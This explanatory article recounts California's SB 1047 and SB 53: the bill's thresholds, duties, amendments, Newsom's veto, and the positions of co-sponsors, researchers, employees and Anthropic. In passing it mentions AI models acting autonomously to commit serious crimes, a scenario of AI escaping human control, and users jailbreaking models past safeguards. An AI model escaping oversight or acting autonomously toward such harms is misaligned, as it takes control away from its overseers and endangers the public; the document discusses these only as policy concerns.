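# How AI safety supporters divided over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

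## What SB 1047 proposed and how it was defeated

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It addressed the risk that the most powerful AI models could cause, or help people cause, mass casualties or comparable disasters. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The next year Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly requires the largest developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

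Industry lobbies opposed SB 1047, but the two bills also divided people who agreed with Wiener about the danger. "AI safety supporters" here means people and groups who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want something done about it, whatever they thought of either bill. They include Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, which backed SB 1047 only cautiously and after asking for large changes. They also include critics who took the risk seriously but thought the bill was a bad way to reduce it.

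In California, a bill's co-sponsors are outside organisations that help a legislator draft and promote it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three co-sponsors for Wiener's bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The opponents it lists include the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

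### Which models and which harms

Developers train an AI model by running a long computation that adjusts its parameters, or weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. The amount of computation is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and SB 1047 used it to decide whom to regulate. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company could also produce a covered model by fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on additional data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations, but the dollar amounts would rise with inflation and only a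 new law could otherwise change them.

A derivative model is a copy or modified version of another model. Derivatives matter most when the original is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, because the developer cannot recall the copies or control what people do to them.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harm of similar severity. The model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Harm did not count if the model only repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

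### What developers had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and derivative under its control. This requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

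The bill's central document was the safety and security protocol (SSP), the developer's written plan for testing the model and preventing critical harm. The plan had to describe the protections and tests, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications by others, and state the conditions for shutting the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and the state Attorney General could request the full text.

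SB 1047 would have required the developer, before release, to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It would have barred the developer from releasing or using the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. For as long as the model stayed in use, the developer would also have had to get an independent audit every year from 1 January 2026, have its chief technology officer or someone more senior sign a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours.

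The general standard was "reasonable care", the test from negligence law. In judging whether a developer had met it, a court would consider how good the SSP was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of competitors with similar models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could fully follow a weak plan and still lose in court.

Under the bill, developers could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who did. This protection covered warnings about models below the thresholds and cases where the company had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and it directed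 the state to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought damages and a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. If a violation caused no harm and posed no imminent threat, the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction requiring compliance.

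### How the text changed after the Senate vote

The Senate had voted in May on a rather different bill. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows what the Assembly received and began to change.

| | Senate version, May 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations, or enough to expect similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million; or a sufficiently expensive fine-tune |
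| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance", with an exemption for models whose developer could rule out dangerous capabilities | "Reasonable care", with no exemption |
| State oversight | A new agency, the Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General, with a nine-member board to approve regulations and guidance |
| Compliance statement | Yearly, under penalty of perjury | Yearly, without the perjury clause |
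| SSP | Copy to the Frontier Model Division | Redacted copy to the public |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 |
| Civil penalties | For violations, whether or not harm had followed | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

Some models above the computing-power threshold would be harmless, so the Senate version exempted developers from most of the duties if they certified that a model had no "hazardous capability." To do so, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had such a capability or might come close to one, as quoted in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption.

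Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, reviewed the near-final text in *Guide to SB 1047* and found both improvements and concessions in the August amendments, many of them along lines Anthropic had suggested. The largest concession limited pre-harm enforcement. Under the amended bill, the state could fine a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred only if there was an imminent threat. The amendments also strengthened outside scrutiny by requiring yearly independent audits and giving the public the right to read developers' safety and security protocols (SSPs).

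### An example

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power and trains a model with 2×10^26 operations. Both figures exceed the final bill's thresholds, so the model is covered and the developer has all the duties above, including the SSP, the shutdown capability and the yearly audit. If the developer tests the model carelessly and it then materially enables a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation or $45 million for a later one. Both penalties are small relative to the damage, with the first equal to 3 percent of it.

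If the developer published the model's weights, a startup could spend $200,000 fine-tuning the model to answer tax questions without taking on any duties under the bill. It would not need an SSP, an audit or any filing with the state. Its version would be a derivative, and the original developer's SSP would already have had to account for such modifications. If the startup's version materially enabled a critical harm because the original developer had taken too little care, the original developer would be liable. The startup would still be subject to ordinary negligence law.

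(The final text is muddled at this point. Its definition of a derivative by fine-tuning mentions only copies whose fine-tuning cost *exceeds* $10 million, which read literally would leave out the startup's version. This looks like a drafting slip. In Mowshowitz's account of the rule, fine-tunes below $10 million are the original developer's responsibility.)

The startup would become responsible only if it passed both fine-tuning thresholds. At the price per operation in this example, 3×10^25 operations cost $22.5 million. A startup that spent $15 million would pass the dollar threshold but not the compute threshold, so the original developer would remain responsible. The bill's campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, told startups that the vast majority of them would have little or no new duty, which is clearly right under the final thresholds. But that leaves open whether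 the original developer would still have published the weights if it was responsible for what strangers did with them.

### From the first draft to the veto

Wiener announced the plan in September 2023 with SB 294, an "intent bill", which outlines future legislation and contains no enforceable rules. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. "Models" later replaced "Systems" in the title.

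At first the bill met almost no opposition in the Capitol. Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page records votes of 9 to 0, 11 to 0 and 5 to 0 in three Senate committees, and the full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 8 to 0 on 18 June and the judiciary committee 9 to 1 on 2 July. Legislators kept amending the bill during this period, adding the $100 million floor on 5 June and the separate threshold for fine-tuning later that month. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page lists the last two amended versions under 19 and 22 August.

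The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes on 29 August. The votes were 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some news reports give a different Assembly count, such as 41 to 9 in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, probably because Assembly members may add their votes after the roll call. The figure to use is 48 to 16.

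The number of senators voting no rose from one in May to nine in August, although most of the amendments had made the bill milder. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, which is 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed with enough votes for that in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. He had until the 30th to decide, and vetoed it the day before.

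### Newsom's reason and the supporters' answer

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" while Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. The bill also didn't take into account where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data, so it would impose strict rules on a large model doing something trivial but none on a small one in a hospital or power station. He concluded that regulation should follow evidence about the actual risks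 of AI systems.

Supporters had addressed the question of size before he raised it. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from the difficulty of writing a rule that covers only the models able to cause massive harm. It treats the computing threshold and the exemption as two ways of getting closer to that target. The threshold was practical too, because the SSP had to be in place before training began, when a developer knows its budget but has no model to test. The threshold also kept the burden off small companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the $100 million floor when it called the requirements "not onerous."

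Newsom and the bill's supporters were talking about different dangers. His test, which looked at the setting in which a system operates, suits an AI that screens job applicants or runs an electrical substation. SB 1047 addressed what anyone with access to a model could do with it. A general-purpose chatbot that can guide someone through building a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is never installed in a high-risk setting such as a hospital.

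Newsom's point about small models is better, but it is an odd reason for a veto. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to regulate the small ones too, not to leave the large ones unregulated. His point does identify a real weakness, which the amendments had made worse. The Senate version also covered models trained with enough computing power to be expected to match the general performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could not have escaped the law by finding a more efficient method. The Assembly removed that clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which regulators had no power to lower. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027. If so, a model as powerful as the ones legislators had in mind in 2024 could have fallen outside the law because it had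 become cheaper to train. Neither version would have covered the small specialised models Newsom mentioned, and he did not propose a test that would.

The three co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded the same day. Their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world. In a statement reproduced in a copy of The Verge's report on the veto, Wiener said that companies aiming to create an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He saw little prospect that Congress would impose any.

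## Why the sponsors wanted existing safety promises made binding

In the same statement, part of a joint release by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, Wiener praised the large AI companies for "admirable commitments" to monitor and reduce the risks of their models, but objected that nobody could enforce those commitments. Much of the supporters' case for SB 1047 was that the leading developers had already promised to do roughly what the bill required, so the law would mainly make those promises binding.

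### What each co-sponsor wanted

The leaders of the three co-sponsors described different concerns in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that announced the bill.

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wanted the state to adopt the industry's best practices against the most severe risks. In 2023 the fund's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. (Opponents of SB 1047 later attacked the business interests of the center's director, Dan Hendrycks.)

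Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, spoke for young people, who would live with AI the longest. She wanted guardrails to protect her generation and later ones, and wanted government, industry and communities to work on safety together.

Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, was more worried about market power. She objected that a handful of companies dominated AI, and much of her statement was about CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Few universities or small companies can afford the computing power to train a large model themselves.

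The plans for the cluster still lacked detail. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of the bill required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants to work out how to choose projects and limit any harm from them. The department could accept private donations and grants on top of whatever the state budget provided. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August amendments moved the cluster to the University of California to support academic and open-source research.

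CalCompute had little to do with making companies keep their safety promises, but it gave a group concerned with economic power a reason to work on a bill about catastrophic risk. It also let Wiener offer something to the researchers and startups that opponents said the bill would hurt. Unions and Hollywood actors joined the supporters later.

### The pledges and the bill's duties

The companies had made their promises on two main occasions. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. In May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, AI developers made further pledges at an international summit in Seoul. In its analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee compared the White House commitments with the bill's duties and concluded that the companies had agreed to "similar safeguards". The table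 adds the Seoul pledges to that comparison.

| What companies pledged | What the final bill required |
|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with independent experts (White House) | Assess models for critical harm before release; have an independent audit every year |
| Invest in security to protect unreleased model weights (White House) | Secure the model against theft before training starts |
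| Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed them (Seoul) | Write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol |
| In the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds (Seoul) | Not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

Wiener pointed to this overlap throughout the campaign. He told KQED that the bill only required companies to do testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". His office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* quotes him as saying that it "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a US Senate committee in 2023 that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release.

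The pledges closely match the bill, with some important differences. Under the Seoul pledge, each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether it had crossed them, whereas SB 1047 defined the harms in law and let a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to check the identity of their largest customers, and the pledges in the table contain no similar provisions. The Seoul pledge went further in one respect, since companies promised not even to *develop* a model whose risks they could not control.

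So a company could sincerely make these pledges and still oppose the bill. It can easily revise a pledge when it learns that a test is useless, and a pledge exposes nobody to a lawsuit. Some supporters were reluctant to accept this. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that OpenAI's complaints did not "seem in good faith", partly because the company had already agreed to most of the requirements. That agreement does show that OpenAI considered such precautions possible and worthwhile, but the company could still have had an honest reason to resist making them law.

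### Why supporters did not trust the promises to last

Supporters expected commercial pressure to weaken the promises. In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, about 80 researchers told Newsom that immense pressure to release models quickly could lead developers to cut corners. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on machine learning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, also signed, and nearly half of the other signers were doctoral students.

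Suppose two companies finish training similar models in the same week. One spends three months testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, while the other releases immediately and takes the customers. If testing is voluntary, the first company loses customers by being careful and may test less next time. If the law requires both to take reasonable care, the second company gains less by skipping the tests. A legal minimum therefore protects companies that already behave well, which may be the best reason for a responsible developer to want regulation.

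The argument only works if the law also covers careless companies. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, had pointed out in August that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. A company that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it gave up the Californian market, which they thought no large developer would do.

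One company's endorsement is in tension with this reasoning. Imbue, a startup that thought it might one day train a covered model, wrote in a letter quoted on the campaign page *Support for SB 1047* that it was "proof" that developers could have robust safety practices and stay competitive. If careful companies can compete anyway, they have less need of a law to protect them. Both claims can be true if safety practices put a company at a disadvantage too small to ruin it. But Imbue was not yet training models of the size the bill covered, so its experience is weak evidence of how much competitive pressure the leading companies face.

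William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had better evidence because they had worked at OpenAI. They had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. They wrote that the company had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and that it had claimed to have strict internal security despite a major breach. They also said OpenAI had made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. They acknowledged that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but attributed this to the models being too weak.

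These are accusations by two critics of one company. The release in India also came before the White House pledges, so it is not evidence that OpenAI broke them. If the critics' account is right, the release does suggest that a company may fail to follow a safety rule that it wrote for itself and that no outsider can enforce.

Supporters cared so much about whistleblowers because the public has no way of knowing when a company quietly skips a test, and its employees are likely to find out first. SB 1047 would have protected employees who spoke up, and it would have let everyone else compare the company's conduct with its published safety and security protocol.

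### The letter from company employees

On 9 September 2024, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement supporting it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signers when the statement appeared, Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number at around 120, and the co-sponsors later claimed more than 120. The signers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Hinton, who used to work at Google, signed this statement as well.

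The signers believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They wanted the companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards, and they called both steps "feasible and appropriate".

The word "feasible" mattered because industry groups had described the bill's requirements as unworkable. Many of the signers knew from the inside how companies build and test these models. According to the San Francisco Standard, as cited by Tech.co, 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind, so they were publicly contradicting their employers. But the signers were a small, self-selected group, so we can't infer from the letter what most people at these companies thought. Staff at rival companies have since organised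 again, asking Washington in a joint statement to support international tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026).

### A legal duty without a prescribed test

Opponents said the science of testing AI was too young to write into law. The academics replied that developers were already testing their models and that SB 1047 did not prescribe a method. The bill required reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable would change as methods improved. A company that found a better way to detect dangerous capabilities could use it without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

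Wiener had chosen this approach deliberately. He told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the right guidelines could not all be specified yet because the field would keep changing. The August amendments went further. Calvin explained that an earlier version required developers to name specific tests before training began, but because testing often means trying something and adjusting, the final bill instead required detailed records of the tests before release.

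Because the bill was flexible, a developer could not know in advance which tests would satisfy a court. The committee, though broadly favourable, called some of the early language "arguably overly vague". On the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who supported the bill, a commenter named Neil predicted that developers would copy each other's plans, because the best defence in court would be to have done what everyone else did. If the shared plan missed a danger, every company would miss it. The worry has some basis, since a court would consider competitors' protocols among other factors. But it would also consider the quality of the plan, which would give a company some reason to do better than the others.

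### When a developer would have to pay

The academics tried to reassure Newsom about liability by listing four conditions. A developer could be responsible for damages only if all of them held:

1. The model caused or materially enabled a critical harm.
2. Its training had passed the bill's thresholds for both computing power and cost.
3. A search engine, a weaker AI model or public information could not have taken the model's place and led to the same harm.
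4. The developer had failed to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of such an outcome.

If a terrorist used a covered model to find instructions that were already easy to find online, the third condition would not be met and the developer would not be liable. If the model gave real help but the developer had tested it well and built sensible safeguards, the fourth condition would not be met.

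The list fairly describes who would pay after a catastrophe, but it makes the bill look a little narrower than it was. It leaves out expensive fine-tunes and, more importantly, the Attorney General's power to act over smaller harms and imminent threats.

The signers also argued that if the fear of liability stopped a company from releasing a model, the company itself must believe that the risk of catastrophe was too high. That seems too strong. A company might hold back because it expected a court to judge careful work unfairly, or because it couldn't predict what the court would call reasonable. (Many of the signers worked with open-weight models, and they accepted that the bill might discourage some open releases.)

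The signers began the letter by admitting that they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", and later added that they did not all agree on which risks were most concerning. One of them was Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about the abilities of current AI systems. The letter is therefore weak evidence for any particular forecast of disaster, but better evidence that a person could support SB 1047 without sharing the most alarming forecasts.

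### How much supporters expected from the bill

In their August letter, Bengio and colleagues called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The bill created no licences, required no government permission to train or release a model, and let companies assess their own risks. Some investors dismissed catastrophic risk as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for it. This is a good answer on liability, since a company would pay only if it caused a disaster. It is a weaker answer on the audits and safety plans, which would have cost companies money even if the danger was not real.

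Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, also thought the bill mild. He had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI and disagreed with the company's opposition to the bill. He wrote that SB 1047 "does remarkably little" considering how fierce the debate was. He presumed that people could already sue a company whose carelessness led to catastrophe. The industry's resistance made sense to him only as fear of what might follow once legislators accepted that worries about AI catastrophe were legitimate. But he pointed out that this fear would be a reason to oppose *any* regulation of AI.

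Aaronson agreed with OpenAI that a federal law would be better, but he supported the state bill because he saw essentially no chance of Congress passing a law soon. He also thought SB 1047 would help only if the dangers of AI grew gradually enough for governments to respond. If AI systems instead improved themselves rapidly and escaped human control, he said, the bill would be like tissue paper in front of a tank.

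Zvi Mowshowitz took that kind of danger more seriously and supported the bill anyway. He too would have preferred a federal law, but he doubted that this was OpenAI's real objection. The company had not named any provision it wanted changed, and it was backing another California bill at the time, on labelling AI-generated content. Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support the same rules if Congress passed them.

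Mowshowitz considered the final bill about as flexible as such a law could be, though he regretted some of the changes. He thought opponents had misunderstood, and helped kill, the exemption for models without dangerous capabilities, which could only have narrowed the bill. He also thought Wiener had gone too far to meet Anthropic's objections to enforcement before harm occurred. He argued that if a company was being obviously reckless, the state should not have to wait for something to go horribly wrong.

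## Why Anthropic wanted liability instead of prescribed safeguards

Mowshowitz thought Wiener had conceded too much to Anthropic, but Anthropic accepted most of the case for SB 1047. It set out its position on 23 July 2024 in a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). "Support if amended" is a formal position in the California legislature, meaning that an organisation does not support a bill as it stands but will if legislators make the changes it lists.

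Anthropic agreed that AI systems would probably soon be able to help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act destructively on their own, and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that leading developers should have something like a safety and security protocol (SSP), be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic wanted that reason to be liability after a catastrophe, whereas SB 1047 let the state judge a company's precautions, and fine it for poor ones, before anything had gone wrong.

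### Why Anthropic expected the state to prescribe the wrong things

Anthropic had been working under its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for less than a year. The policy, which Anthropic described as the industry's first, calls for testing each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities and for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a risk threshold. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent months drafting it but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. After a second launch, Anthropic still considered the policy effective and a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

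Anthropic concluded that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. In a mature industry, regulators can turn what engineers have already learned into rules and punish companies that ignore them. But legislators and officials might pick the wrong precautions for AI, and companies would then spend their effort complying with bad rules. Anthropic compared safety plans to "wet clay" and feared that early rules would entrench poor practices across the industry.

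Anthropic's experience is good evidence that a company will need to rewrite its first safety plan. It is weaker evidence against enforcing such plans, because SB 1047 required developers to review their plans every year and let them make changes at other times if they sent the state the new version.

The bill was also less prescriptive than Anthropic suggested, though more so than its defenders later claimed. The 3 July version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the one Anthropic was answering, contained no list of approved tests. But each developer had to identify, before training, "specific tests and test results" that would give reasonable assurance of safety, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic objected that a training run can last several months, which makes it impractical to settle every test in advance. (The academics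 who assured Newsom that SB 1047 prescribed no method were describing the amended bill.)

The developer also had to "consider" guidance from the Frontier Model Division, the proposed new state agency. Ignoring that guidance would have been a real legal risk, because the division would also have advised the Attorney General on possible violations and proposed instructions for juries, including how its own regulations should figure in them. Anthropic worried that the division would have a broad, vague mandate and no first-hand experience of building advanced models, and that its political agenda might harm startups and independent developers too.

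Anthropic described one of the bill's requirements as stricter than it was. It wrote that developers' tests had to give reasonable assurance that a system would not cause a catastrophe. The July text required reasonable assurance that the model posed no *unreasonable risk* of causing one, and stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

### How the deterrence model would have worked

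Anthropic called its alternative a deterrence model. A company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol (SSP), but the company would decide what the SSP contained. Before a catastrophe, the state could act mainly against companies that had no SSP or were dishonest about theirs. If a poor SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

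Anthropic's detailed list of changes also allowed the state to act against a developer that failed to implement its own plan. If the plan promised to test whether a model can help design a pathogen and the developer skipped the test, the state could act immediately. If the plan never mentioned pathogens, the state could act only if a catastrophe was imminent. But if a terrorist later used the model to make a pathogen, the gap in the plan would count against the developer in court.

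A company could therefore give the state less to enforce by promising less. Anthropic relied on the threat of liability to prevent this, but the threat works only if companies take it seriously years ahead. Anthropic also favoured leaving the choice to developers because they know their own technology best and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Honest sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". A sceptic who turned out to be wrong would also endanger many other people.

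Anthropic also had to explain why a developer should be liable for a crime that someone else committed. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, Anthropic argued, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can in principle train an AI system to avoid destructive behaviour, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. On this view, the bill mostly clarified existing tort law, the law under which people sue for harm.

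Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047 from the start, used computers to argue against this kind of liability in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He asked readers to imagine a law in 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made manufacturers responsible for any major harm someone accomplished with a computer. He was sure the industry would have turned out worse. Ball also pointed out that users could "jailbreak" nearly all existing AI models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

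Much of this disagreement depends on how well safeguards work. If a determined user can always get past them, an AI developer is more like a laptop manufacturer than Anthropic suggested. But Anthropic's standard required only reasonable measures, and a developer that can make misuse much harder has more control than a laptop manufacturer.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 if legislators made all its proposed changes, but "may or may not" do so if they made only some. Other companies were less willing to bargain over details. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

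Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, as the bill passed Wicks's committee, and said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a statement in which he acknowledged that they did not include every change that every group wanted. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

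| Subject | Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | No division, but an existing agency has some of its powers |
| Enforcement before harm | Only against a company that has no SSP, does not follow it or lies about it, or when catastrophe is imminent | Fines on developers for unsafe practices only after harm or in an imminent threat; injunctions for any violation |
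| Uniform public prices for computing power and access to models | Delete the requirement | No such requirement |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Delete the requirement | Requirement remains |
| Whistleblower protection | Cover only direct employees, and only reports of false statements or failure to follow the SSP | Covers contractors too, and warnings about dangerous models even if the company has broken no law |
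| Perjury | Remove the reference | No reference to perjury |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

The Frontier Model Division was Anthropic's biggest institutional complaint, and Ball exaggerated when he said it survived "in all but name". The existing Government Operations Agency would have adjusted the computing thresholds, issued safety guidance and written rules for auditors, all subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. It would not have taken over the division's other tasks, such as charging developers fees, publishing anonymised incident reports, advising the Attorney General on violations and proposing jury instructions. Mowshowitz also noted that the remaining guidance was not mandatory. Ball argued more convincingly that companies might treat the guidance as a rule anyway, and the final bill still required them to consider it.

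Anthropic lost most of the argument over whistleblowers. It supported protecting them in principle but feared that the bill's broad wording would encourage spurious reports that leaked trade secrets or had little to do with catastrophe. It also complained that the rules for contractors could reach anyone from data labellers to food vendors. According to Calvin, Wiener's concession was to drop the requirement that contractors have their own whistleblowing systems, because their staff could use the developer's.

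Anthropic's narrower wording on whistleblowers would have suited its own deterrence model poorly. Under that model, nobody outside the company would test the quality of a plan until after a disaster. The only early warning might come from an employee who thought the company was faithfully following a dangerously weak plan, and Anthropic's wording would have given that employee no protection beyond existing California law.

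Anthropic's objection to a 72-hour deadline for incident reports was more practical. Drawing on its experience running AI models, it said the deadline would distract the people trying to deal with the incident. This is plausible for a confusing malfunction, but 15 days is a long time to wait if someone has stolen a model's weights. A short first notice followed by a fuller report might have met both concerns, but neither Anthropic's letter nor the final bill included this.

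Wiener also met several smaller requests at least partly:

- **Testing.** Developers no longer had to name their tests before training, but outsiders still had to be able to repeat them. The final text also made clear that a developer could use a model for evaluation before completing its safety assessment. Anthropic had warned that the July wording might forbid outside testing of a model until someone had tested it.
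- **Fine-tuning.** Anthropic wanted a company to become responsible for a modified model if the modification cost more than $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The final bill used a flat $10 million alongside a computing threshold. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have set the line at $100 million.
- **Deleting models.** The July text let a court order a developer to delete a dangerous model. Anthropic proposed destroying all but a few highly secure copies. Wiener removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies, but a court could still grant any relief it considered appropriate.
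- **Critical harm.** Anthropic wanted to exclude authorised military and intelligence operations, and to remove the catch-all for other harms of similar severity. The catch-all stayed. The final bill gave way only where its duties would strictly conflict with a federal contract.

Anthropic had asked that the quality of a company's SSP be "a factor" when courts decided whether the company had taken reasonable care. The final bill made it one, which may have been Anthropic's most important success. Ball thought the bill had lost part of the proposal, because he had understood Anthropic to mean that the SSP would largely decide who was liable, though he acknowledged that others read it differently. His reading fits Anthropic's summary of its framework, but Wiener's change was close to the specific amendment Anthropic requested.

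### What the state could still do before harm

The final amended bill had different conditions for fines and for court orders. The Los Angeles Times accurately reported that the Attorney General could impose penalties if there was harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic was also right when it later told Newsom that the Attorney General kept broad authority to enforce the entire bill through injunctions, including before any harm.

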